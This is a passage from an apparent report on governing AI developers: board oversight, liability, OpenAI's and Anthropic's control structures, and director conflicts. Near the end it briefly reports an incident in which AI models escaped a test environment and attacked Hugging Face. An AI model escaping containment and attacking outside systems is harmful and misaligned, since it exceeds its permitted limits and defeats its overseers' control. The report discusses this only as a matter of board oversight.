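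British regulators turned such advice into a tool they could use with companies. The COMAH Competent Authorities' *Major Hazard Leadership Intervention Tool* (2022) draws on the OECD guidance, the accidents at Texas City and Deepwater Horizon, and principles that industry and regulators wrote together after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. A company's leaders may therefore have to discuss their oversight with a regulator who has seen how other sites do it.

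After the Texas City explosion, the US Department of Energy (2007), which is responsible for nuclear weapons plants and laboratories, circulated the Baker Panel's findings to its facilities. American nuclear power companies already had guidance from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. The institute's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) calls for a written line of responsibility for nuclear safety from the board to the individual worker. It also advises board members to visit plants and judge for themselves how well managers are doing.

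The institute wrote those principles after a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure. No one was hurt, so a board that tracked only injuries would have seen nothing wrong.

AI directors could easily adopt the personal test and the visits. Each director should be able to describe the worst accident the company could plausibly cause, the safeguards against it and the evidence that they work. On a visit, directors might watch staff test a model and talk to them without their managers present. They would learn less than they would at a refinery, because a flaw in the design of a capability test isn't visible in the way a rusting pipe is.

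### When stockholders can sue over poor oversight

Directors of a Delaware company can also be sued for failing to oversee it. Lawyers call this a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million following investigations into its payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them the information they need. He also called the claim possibly the hardest in corporate law for a plaintiff to win.

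The Delaware Supreme Court settled the test for holding directors liable for failed oversight in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Stockholders must show either that the directors utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls, or that they had a system and consciously failed to monitor it. In both cases the directors must have known that they were neglecting their duty. Knowing neglect is a breach of the duty of loyalty, so the company's charter cannot shield them from damages.

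Most claims fail because even a weak oversight system counts as having one, and because careless directors have usually not acted in bad faith. The claim also belongs to the company, so stockholders must usually persuade the court that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue its own members. They must do this with specific facts, before they can question anyone under oath. Much of their evidence comes from company records, and a 2025 amendment to Delaware law generally limits them to formal documents such as minutes and board papers.

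*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the best-known exception. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and in 2015 a listeria outbreak from its factories killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received warnings that never reached the directors. Blue Bell replied that it followed food regulations and that managers told the board about operations in general. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for the company and the board had apparently made no effort of its own to monitor it.

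The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. Stockholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the audit committee looked mainly at financial risk, and that safety reports reached directors only when management chose to send them. They also alleged that the board treated the first crash largely as a public relations and legal problem. The court allowed claims against the directors to proceed under both parts of the test. The parties settled for $237.5 million, paid by insurers, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety expertise. Neither the Blue Bell nor the Boeing ruling decided whether the allegations were true.

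Two other cases are more relevant to AI. In the *Clovis Oncology* case of 2019, directors allegedly ignored signs that managers were overstating a cancer drug's results by breaking the rules of its clinical trial, and the court let the claim go ahead. Directors of an AI company who knew that staff had not followed a required safety test might be in a similar position. In 2022, the court dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose compromised product had let attackers into its customers' systems. The board had heard little about cybersecurity, but the stockholders had not shown that the company broke the law or that the directors acted in bad faith.

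None of these cases involved an AI developer, so we can only infer how they would apply to one. Model safety looks "mission critical" for a company whose main product is a powerful model. The SolarWinds ruling suggests that a plaintiff would have a much stronger case if the developer had also broken a specific law. California passed one such law in 2025, requiring large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Stockholders would also need to show a loss to the company, so they could recover little after a disaster that hurt only outsiders and cost the developer nothing.

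An AI board can meet the legal minimum fairly easily. It needs a committee responsible for model safety, regular time on the agenda, a rule on what management must report, and minutes showing that directors followed up warnings. BP's board would have met much of that standard before the Texas City explosion, because it had a committee and annual reports, but it was still misled by the figures.

### Which AI figure could mislead a board

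The share of harmful requests that a model refuses is probably the closest AI equivalent of an injury rate. It is easy to count and improves with effort, and a higher rate reflects a real benefit to users. But most of those requests are ordinary misuse, and the more serious risks have separate causes, as they did at BP. A developer could improve its refusals every quarter while its models became more useful to a skilled attacker or its weights became easier to steal.

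Other familiar figures can mislead in similar ways.

| Reassuring figure | How it could improve while a severe danger grew | What a board could request with it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests refused | Filters stop common misuse but not a determined expert | Results from skilled testers on the most dangerous subjects alone |
| Average score on safety tests | Good results on many tests hide a failure on one | The worst result for each danger and each model |
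| Number of reported incidents | Staff report less, or fewer people are looking | Near misses, how staff found them and which investigations are overdue |
| Share of required tests completed | Staff finish every test, but the tests miss what the model can do | Abilities that outsiders found and staff had missed |

The Basel principles call for reports that show individual risks as well as the total, and that state the weaknesses of the estimates. Both requirements would have helped BP's directors, and an AI board could impose them immediately.

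### What AI boards have to do without

Banks and refineries can also check their measures against experience. The Basel principles call on banks to compare their risk estimates regularly with what actually happened. A bank with thousands of past loans can discover that it underestimated defaults. An AI developer has no comparable record of catastrophes to check its estimates against. Near misses help, but nobody yet knows which of them predict a disaster, so a board cannot tell how much an improvement in an indicator has reduced the danger.

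Several bank rules would be weaker if applied to AI developers, which have no licensing regulator. Nobody outside the company approves the choice of chief risk officer, hears why that person left or compares one developer's controls with another's. A controlling nonprofit or an independent trust can do some of this for its own company, but it can't compare developers unless competitors share their results.

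Engineering standards matter just as much. The Baker Panel could identify overdue inspections and badly managed relief valves because BP and its industry had written down what good practice was. A reviewer at an AI developer can check whether staff followed the company's own safety framework, but has no equally settled standard for showing that the framework is too weak. Until one exists, an AI board needs outside experts to critique both the framework and the company's compliance with it.

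Some scholars doubt that the older industries are good models. Michael Power, an accounting professor, argued in *The risk management of nothing* (2009) that banks' risk systems had come to focus on documents and audit trails, and that a single "risk appetite" concealed disagreements within an organisation. His criticism fits Silicon Valley Bank well. It also gives an AI board reason to want evidence that somebody has stopped or changed a project because of a limit, since a written statement alone proves little.

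The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that whether a model is safe depends on who uses it and for what, which tests of the model alone cannot establish. A request for a persuasive email, for example, may contain no sign that the sender is a fraudster. A refinery's operator, by contrast, controls most of what happens inside the plant. The comparison with process safety is therefore strongest for what an AI developer controls, such as the security of its weights, the quality of its tests and its own use of unreleased models. To oversee misuse after release, the board also needs information from customers, victims and the police, and a refinery's safety reports don't show how to collect it.

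## Deciding who appoints and removes the board

Rules on risk committees and safety officers depend on directors keeping their seats after an unpopular decision. Suppose an AI company's seven-member board votes four to three to delay a profitable model. Anyone who can replace one of the four can reverse the decision. So when an organisation's stakeholders disagree about something important, whoever can appoint and remove directors decides whose view prevails.

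The power to remove directors matters most once a dispute has begun, because directors owe their loyalty to the organisation and may defy whoever chose them. Control also depends on who can fill vacancies and change the board's size. For example, a body that elects three of five directors loses its majority if someone else adds two seats and fills them. All of these rights offer little protection if another party can rewrite the document that grants them.

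### Stockholders, founders and funders

In an ordinary company each share usually carries one vote, so investors who want faster growth and hold a majority of the shares can vote out directors who delay a model. Investors who worry about safety could also vote out directors if they held a majority, but a delay costs all investors money, including them.

Many technology companies give their founders shares with extra votes. Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half the votes at Meta while owning less than 15% of its shares. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, through similar shares. A founder in this position can shield an expensive safety decision from investors. But a founder who wants to release a model can also replace directors who don't.

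A national institute has no shares, so its governing document determines who appoints the trustees. A government that provides most of the funding may want to choose the chair, and each founding university may want to nominate a trustee. But ministers' priorities change after elections, and a university's nominee may be reluctant to close a programme that pays the university's researchers. A funder can also get its way without any seats by threatening to withdraw funding. The Alan Turing Institute's chief executive resigned in 2025 amid government pressure. An institute can at least prevent either side from dismissing trustees over a single finding or project. It could limit the funder and the universities to a minority of seats each, have an independent panel fill the rest, and allow removal only for reasons listed in its governing document.

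OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved the power away from ordinary stockholders, OpenAI to a nonprofit and Anthropic to a trust and its founders.

### OpenAI's settlement with two attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would have kept a minority stake and run charitable programmes in fields such as health and education. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and reviewed the plan. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised plan that kept the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation,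 in control.

That control rests on a special class of shares in OpenAI Group called Class N stock. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the Foundation alone can appoint the company's directors as long as it holds this stock, so an investor who bought half of the company's other shares could not appoint any.

Other stockholders have some power to remove directors, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates. A two-thirds vote of the shares can dismiss a director, but the other stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation owned 26% of the shares after the restructuring. If it opposed a removal and every share voted, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to be in favour. New investment may since have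 cut the Foundation's stake to about 22%, which would lower the required proportion to 86%. Investors could punish a director they thought too cautious by removing them, but the Foundation would appoint the replacement.

The memorandum lists six actions that the company cannot take without the Foundation's written approval:

- amending its corporate governance guidelines
- changing the part of its charter that states its mission
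- selling the company or material assets
- issuing more Class N stock
- creating other shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for some ordinary stock
- changing its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N stock.

Most items on the list prevent the company from bypassing the Foundation's power to appoint directors. Without the list, the company could have created a new class of shares with its own right to choose directors. The list does not cover the budget, the choice of chief executive or ordinary commercial contracts. The Foundation influences those decisions mainly through its choice of directors, apart from the separate powers of its safety committee.

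The Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material reduction in the stock's rights. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The notice requirement doesn't give the attorney general a veto, but it allows time to go to court if the directors seem to be breaching their duties. OpenAI's planned stock market listing may be the first big test. Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked the company to confirm that the Class N powers will remain after the listing.

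### One group of people on two boards

When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also joined the board of OpenAI Group. One of OpenAI's stated reasons, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, was "to avoid fragmented governance". By September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors sat on both boards. To remove a company director for neglecting the mission, the Foundation's directors would have to vote against a colleague whose decisions most of them had shared.

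Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that if these directors put the company first, the nonprofit's control would be effectively meaningless. Class N stock would then mostly protect the sitting directors from large investors such as Microsoft. Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, called the control "illusory" because no one had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

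Weissman's claim is too strong. The nonprofit's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, although he returned within days, and Kolter testified in May 2026 that the safety committee had formally requested two model delays. But Kolter has no vote on the company's board, and his committee's requests do not show how the nine directors who sit on both boards would vote if investors' interests conflicted with the mission.

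Overlap does have the practical advantage that directors on both boards hear about the company's plans first-hand, whereas a separate nonprofit board might know only what the company chose to report. The settlement provides another way to get that information. It lets Kolter attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer and receive whatever its directors regularly receive. A nonprofit setting up a similar structure could keep most of its directors off the company's board and give each of them the same rights.

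The settlement addresses the overlap in two ways. Directors with both roles must attend annual training on their separate duties, given jointly by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Within a year of the restructuring, the Foundation also had to have a second director who did not sit on the company's board.

In September 2026, shortly before that deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its own board and made him a non-voting observer on the company's. Christiano had led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021, and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. His appointment met Delaware's condition that two Foundation directors, including Kolter, sit outside the company's board. But California's condition calls for a "current" Foundation director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which, read literally,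 would have required someone to give up a company seat. Nobody did, so nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards.

The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company it controls. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and it will receive significantly more shares if the company's share price increases more than tenfold after 15 years. That money would pay for charitable work, but Not For Private Gain warns that the prospect of this gain could make the Foundation favour speed when the public needs caution. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by giving the power to people with no financial stake in the company.

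### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, who together control a single Class T share in Anthropic. The share lets them elect and remove a set number of directors. It pays them nothing and they cannot sell it, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*.

Anthropic created the Class T stock in 2023 and phased in its power. At first, the Trust could elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised the Trust a majority within four years. It said it was waiting because a young company often works best with few people to consult, and because a gradual start would allow corrections to an experimental design. The board later grew to seven. In 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the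 drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority.

The Trust cannot give management orders. It also cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so it would have to elect directors willing to do so. In 2023, its class T stock entitled it to advance notice of certain major actions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) goes further, reporting that the Trust can stop company decisions.

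After Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen there, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, thought it could, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Her view has become more plausible since the Trust gained its majority, because four directors can outvote the other three.

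### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now choose their own successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. They serve one-year terms so that they regularly judge one another's work. Weinberg and Pau report that trustees often attend board meetings and earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Their income depends on reappointment but not on Anthropic's share price, because they receive no shares.

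The Trust has had trouble keeping its places filled. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, had finished their terms and that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had joined. In August Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. That left three trustees: Neil Buddy Shah, the last of the original five; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair; and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. If they decide by majority, two people could choose most of the board of a company worth more than $1 trillion.

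Cuéllar's move may not have affected anything he did as a trustee, but other trustees now know such a move is possible, and any who hope for a senior job at Anthropic have a reason not to upset its management. Governance codes usually cover the reverse case, in which a former employee becomes an independent director. Barring trustees from working for the company for two or three years after they leave would deal with most of the problem.

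Empty board seats can matter even more, because a trust that takes too long to find a director can lose its majority without any change to its powers. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant in October 2026. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. Organisations copying the design could set a deadline for filling a vacancy, or let the trust name a temporary director.

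### Is the Trust too weak?

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made the best-known case against the Trust, before it had its majority. The argument starts from a "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had not published the size of that supermajority, and a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might have held enough shares to reach it. Even without a vote, trustees who knew that investors could abolish the Trust might avoid doing anything investors disliked. AI Lab Watch also took the secrecy as a bad sign, reasoning that Anthropic would have published the terms if they made the Trust look strong.

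Readers disagreed about the word "powerless". One argued that legal and political limits on a power don't abolish it. That reader would have accepted the word only if investors could easily override the Trust, for instance by a simple majority, and put the chance of this below 5%. Another replied that OpenAI's board also had the formal power to dismiss Altman but could not enforce the dismissal. A third suggested an innocent reason for the secrecy, that the terms might be strong and Anthropic might not want to alarm investors.

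AI Lab Watch was also unsure about a clause that lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, enforce the Trust. A commenter convincingly explains that somebody needs the right to sue because the Long-Term Benefit Trust exists for a purpose and has no beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue trustees who break its terms. That right would let the company and stockholders hold trustees to the Trust's terms, which is different from overruling a decision the trustees were entitled to make. Even so, the company and investors who can enforce the Trust are the ones it is supposed to restrain. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, answers to two attorneys general acting for the public.

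Some of the doubts have since eased. The Trust got its majority within the promised four years. Until then, Morley and colleagues explain, the trustees and directors could agree changes to the Trust's powers between themselves. Changes now need either the trustees and the stockholders together or a supermajority of stockholders, and the size of that supermajority was designed to grow over time. Anthropic's charter contained no way for stockholders to override the Trust when loops examined it in October 2026, so the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which is still private. Publishing the threshold would show how much formal protection the Trust has, but not whether its trustees would risk a fight with investors.

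### The founders' Class F share

On 18 August 2026 Weinberg and Pau reported that Anthropic planned to give its seven founders extra votes, but could not establish how many. The founders had needed to sell so much of the company to raise money that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, owned only about 2%. Anthropic made the details public in its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October.

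Anthropic's seven founders control Founder LLC, which holds one Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, and at least four of the founders have to agree on how to cast them. By comparison, one person has the deciding votes at Meta and at SpaceX.

The Class F share carries no vote on the directors whom the Trust elects, but it does on the other three, who include Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board. In 2023 Anthropic created a seat for a director elected by its newer investors, to represent their views directly. But after the listing, those investors vote alongside the founders and cannot outvote them.

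The founders also have some influence over the Trust's majority. Head Topics reports that the Trust elects three directors by itself and nominates a fourth, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that director. The founders were expected to control that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder elects most of the board. The Trust's power qualifies Anthropic for the exemption, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and Anthropic has used it to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

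The Trust is sure of choosing only three of the seven directors, although it is usually described as picking four. The founders are also sure of three, and the seventh has to be acceptable to both sides. If the two sides disagreed, the seventh director could cast the deciding vote, and neither side could remove that director alone. If the seat were empty, each side could block a majority, and the result would depend on the rule for ties.

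### A worked vote

To see how the founders' votes affect the Trust's security, suppose that every share votes and that stockholders need 85% of the votes to abolish the Trust. Reports have mentioned the 85% figure, but it is an assumption here because it does not appear in Anthropic's 2023 description of the Trust, the account by Morley and colleagues, or Weinberg and Pau's article.

With one vote a share and about 2% of the company each, the seven founders would have 14% of the votes. Everyone else would have 86%, just enough to abolish the Trust over the founders' objections.

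Companies that favour their founders often give each founder's share several votes. With a hypothetical ten votes per share, the founders' 14% would carry 140 votes against 86 for everyone else, or about 62% of the total.

Anthropic's actual arrangement has almost the same result. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder's ordinary shares carry 1.6% of the total vote after the listing. Together, the seven founders' ordinary shares carry 11.2%, and the Class F share brings their total to 61.3%.

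| Voting rule | Founders' votes | Everyone else's votes | Could everyone else reach 85% without the founders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote a share, with founders owning 14% | 14% | 86% | Yes, by one point |
| Ten votes for each founder's share (hypothetical) | 62% | 38% | No |
| Anthropic's Class F share plus the founders' ordinary shares | 61% | 39% | No |

The founders could probably block an 85% vote even if the Class F share did not count. Each holds about 3.2% of the Class A stock, the ordinary voting shares that the public can buy, or about 22.4% together. That is higher than their stake in the whole company, at least partly because Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have no general vote. OpenAI also has Class N stock, but its version carries control. If Amazon and Google hold Anthropic's Class N shares, AI Lab Watch's fear that they could abolish the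 Trust is much less justified than it was.

On these assumptions, outside investors can no longer abolish the Trust if the founders are united against abolition. The founders can't abolish it alone either, because they would need another 23.7% of the votes, or about three-fifths of those they don't already control. The Trust is therefore safest while the founders want to keep it, and most at risk when they and most investors oppose the trustees. That could easily happen in an urgent safety dispute, with the trustees wanting to stop a model and everyone else wanting to release it.

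The founders' control is also unusually durable. Founders who hold shares with ten votes each lose voting power as they sell them or the company issues more stock, but the Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes whatever the founders' economic stake, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Individual founders can lose their place in Founder LLC if they quit or sell too many shares. The special votes begin to lapse once two or fewer founders or their successors remain.

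After that, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. Even if the Trust had also ceased to exist by then, a hostile buyer would need to win at least two annual elections to replace most of the board.

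## Choosing members, managing conflicts and giving the board enough time and staff

In AI, the board candidates who understand the evidence best often have worked for a developer, own shares in one or might want a job at one. Candidates without such ties may have to accept management's explanation of a test result. Both kinds of member need time to read the evidence and staff to help them question it.

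### Building a skills matrix

A skills matrix is a table that lists the abilities a board needs and shows which members have them. Boards often list professions, such as law, finance and technology. "Technology" is too broad for a technical body, because it covers both a director who ran a software company and one who has designed tests for dangerous capabilities. A better matrix starts from the decisions the board expects to make in the next two or three years. For each decision, the board writes down what evidence it will receive and what a member would need to ask about it. Before a release, for example, somebody should ask whether the testers gave the model enough attempts.

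The board then scores each member on each skill. A simple scale is 0 for no knowledge, 1 for being able to follow an explanation, 2 for being able to spot a weak answer and 3 for having done the work. People tend to overrate themselves, so a recruiter could give candidates an old test report with a known flaw and see what they ask. For each essential skill, at least two members should score 2 or more, because a conflict of interest may keep one of them out of a decision.

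When The Information listed OpenAI's directors in late 2025, most came from business, law and public service. They included a former director of the National Security Agency, a former general counsel of Sony and a former head of the Gates Foundation. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was the only AI researcher from outside the company. Paul Christiano has since become the second, but neither has a vote on the board of OpenAI Group, where people with other backgrounds make the commercial decisions.

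### Technical experts

An expert can notice what a report leaves out, which is much harder than following what it contains. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified in May 2026 that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had formally requested two delays and had often delayed a model by asking for more data before its final review.

Experts may also be more willing to disagree with management. On the day he joined the Foundation's board, Christiano (2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

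But the field is small. Christiano used to lead a research team at OpenAI, and METR, a charity that now assesses OpenAI's models, began inside a nonprofit he founded. He may have to judge reports that his former colleagues wrote about OpenAI.

Deference is harder to deal with because no one has to declare it. Once a board has an expert, the other members may stop reading the technical papers and simply adopt the expert's opinion as the board's decision. That opinion may be poor outside the expert's speciality, since someone who studies how models reason may know little about pathogens. The chair can ask the other members to send questions before the meeting and to speak before the expert does. The minutes should give the reasons for a decision in words that every member could defend.

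On balance, a technical board should include experts, even if some have ties that could create conflicts of interest. The board can manage ties it knows about, but if its members cannot follow the evidence, they have to trust the people they oversee.

### Declaring a conflict and stepping aside

A member has a conflict of interest when something other than the organisation's purposes gives them a reason to prefer one outcome. Members should declare their interests before they join, every year, and within days of any change. The declaration should cover shares, paid work, past employers, close family and job offers. The board's secretary enters each interest in a register, with its approximate value, the decisions it could affect and the action the board has chosen. At each meeting the chair compares the register with the agenda.

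When a member has a conflict of interest, someone else should decide how to handle it. The usual remedy is recusal, which means staying out of the decision. A weak recusal covers only the vote. In a full recusal, the member also gets no papers on the subject, leaves the room during the discussion, and does not propose the deal or lobby anyone about it. The minutes record when the member left and returned. A member who often has to leave should sell the interest or give up one of the conflicting roles.

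The register relies on members to disclose their own conflicts. Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director from 2020 to 2023, also worked for Elon Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018. According to Local News Matters (2026), she did not tell OpenAI's leaders that he was the father of her children until July 2022, when a media outlet was about to report it. The board allowed her to remain a director.

Recusal also deprives the organisation of that member's knowledge. Christiano has kept his advisory post at CAISI, the US government unit that evaluates advanced models, but in that post he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The restriction does not limit his work at OpenAI. It makes sense because rival developers might object to an OpenAI director testing their models, but CAISI loses his help with its main task. He would also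 still know anything confidential he has already learned about those rivals.

### Helion, Reddit and Cerebras

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has no direct stake in OpenAI but has invested in many other companies. In May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer showed a document listing Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

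The largest holding was a $1.7 billion stake in Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant. Altman testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal. He said he was recused "on both sides" from the agreement that followed in 2024 and did not sign it, but by the time he stepped aside he had already recommended the idea to the board. Zilis's testimony partly supports his account. She said the board knew about his interest and that of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and that neither man voted, though she still thought the proposal "super out of left field".

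A later proposal shows why a board should examine a deal's valuation as well as the amount invested, because a high valuation can raise the value of shares an executive already owns. In a letter asking OpenAI for its conflict policies, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited news reports that Altman had proposed investing about $500 million of OpenAI's money in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. Reuters put Helion's existing valuation at $5.4 billion. At the higher valuation, Altman's stake would have been worth about $11 billion on paper, before dilution from the new shares.

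Altman, who held a large stake in Reddit, took a more active part in its 2024 content deal with OpenAI. He told the court that the board was to approve any final terms and that he had other people in the room. He called this a standard corporate recusal. According to GeekWire, he also said that the board wanted him involved because he had the most context. The board's decision may have been reasonable, but someone who negotiates a deal has not recused himself from it in the ordinary sense.

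Campaign groups have focused on OpenAI's contract with the chip maker Cerebras. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 groups, told California's attorney general that OpenAI leaders' shares in Cerebras were evidence of self-dealing, according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Bosses Face Sacramento Heat Over Cerebras Chip Ties* (2026). The coalition named Altman, Brockman, the director Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, gives a similar list without Sutskever, citing evidence from the Musk trial.

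The trial evidence supports part of this. The court document valued Altman's Cerebras stake at $3.2 million, far less than his Helion holding. Brockman accepted under questioning that the contract might have made his own shares more valuable, according to AIChief's *We finished with the Microsoft investment pretty quickly*. The claim about D'Angelo is based on Cerebras's filing with securities regulators, and neither trial report mentions him having a stake. Sutskever had left OpenAI more than a year before the deal. The campaigners' figure of $20 billion for the contract is sound. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) initially reported more than $10 billion, but Cerebras later disclosed more than $20 billion, as Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* notes.

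Whether owning shares in a supplier amounts to self-dealing depends on who knew about the shares, who negotiated and whether the price was fair. OpenAI has not published enough to settle those questions. The court did not settle them either, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

### Directors who run customers

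In July 2026 OpenAI appointed as directors the chief executives of two banks that use its products, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. Not For Private Gain counts six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The other four it counts are Altman; D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a major customer; Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose investment firm is a partner in a fund for AI data centres; and Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards and runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.

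OpenAI can reply that its settlement lets the company's board judge which relationships compromise a director. Taylor also promised to step aside whenever Sierra's business might overlap with OpenAI's (Robison, 2024, *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he'll recuse himself*). But the settlement also requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, which means at least five of the nine. Only three are not on the campaigners' list, so to comply, OpenAI must be treating at least two of the five listed outsiders as independent, though it has not said which ones or why.

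The ties differ in strength. BNY is a large bank, and its spending on OpenAI's products may matter little to it. Sierra depends on the quality of the models it builds on, so Taylor, its chief executive, could benefit from almost any model OpenAI releases. He can leave the room when the board discusses a contract with Sierra, but he cannot do the same for every discussion of a new model and still chair the board. An organisation in that position needs a different chair for those decisions, or a committee whose members have no such ties.

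### Independence without time or staff

A director with no conflicts still adds little if they only have time to read management's summary. Not For Private Gain makes this criticism of the SSC, which consists of part-time directors and has no publicly known staff of its own. Testimony at the Musk trial partly supports the criticism. Taylor indicated that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research and described it as a grantmaking organisation. Kolter confirmed that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. The committee may still get help from the company's employees under a private agreement, but those employees' careers depend on the management that the committee oversees.

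*OpenAI Report Card* overstates the settlement when it says that the Foundation must staff the SSC properly. The memorandum with the California Attorney General does not mention staff for the committee. It obliges the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. The Foundation could therefore insist on more help, but most of its directors also sit on the board of the company that would supply it.

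Reviewing a single incident can take more time than a director has. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Spending one minute on each would take nearly 1,200 hours, about five times the time available to a director who gives the board 30 eight-hour days a year. No director should read all the messages and files, but someone who works for the committee should be able to choose a sample without asking management which ones matter.

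Reformers have suggested giving boards full-time members, independent lawyers and a research office. Critics of Anthropic's trust, for instance, want at least one trustee to work full time and talk regularly to employees. A full-time member would learn far more about the organisation, but would depend on the salary and might come to think like a manager. Defenders of the trust reply that it is a backstop and was never meant to run the company.

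Letting the board choose its own lawyer is the cheapest of these reforms. The lawyer can tell members what they may demand, how to handle a conflict and whether management is reading the rules too narrowly. This advice matters most when a nonprofit and its company disagree, because the company's lawyers represent the company. However, a lawyer cannot judge the quality of a capability test.

The board could hire four or five technical staff for a research office, and only the board could dismiss them. They would rerun some tests, read incident logs and draft questions for members. The office would have to compete with developers for these staff, so they would be expensive. Five people at $2 million each would cost $10 million a year, about 1% of the $1 billion that the OpenAI Foundation planned in March 2026 to spend over the following year. For a large developer, a research office, together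 with a lawyer on call and a committee chair who works at least half time, is the best of the three reforms.

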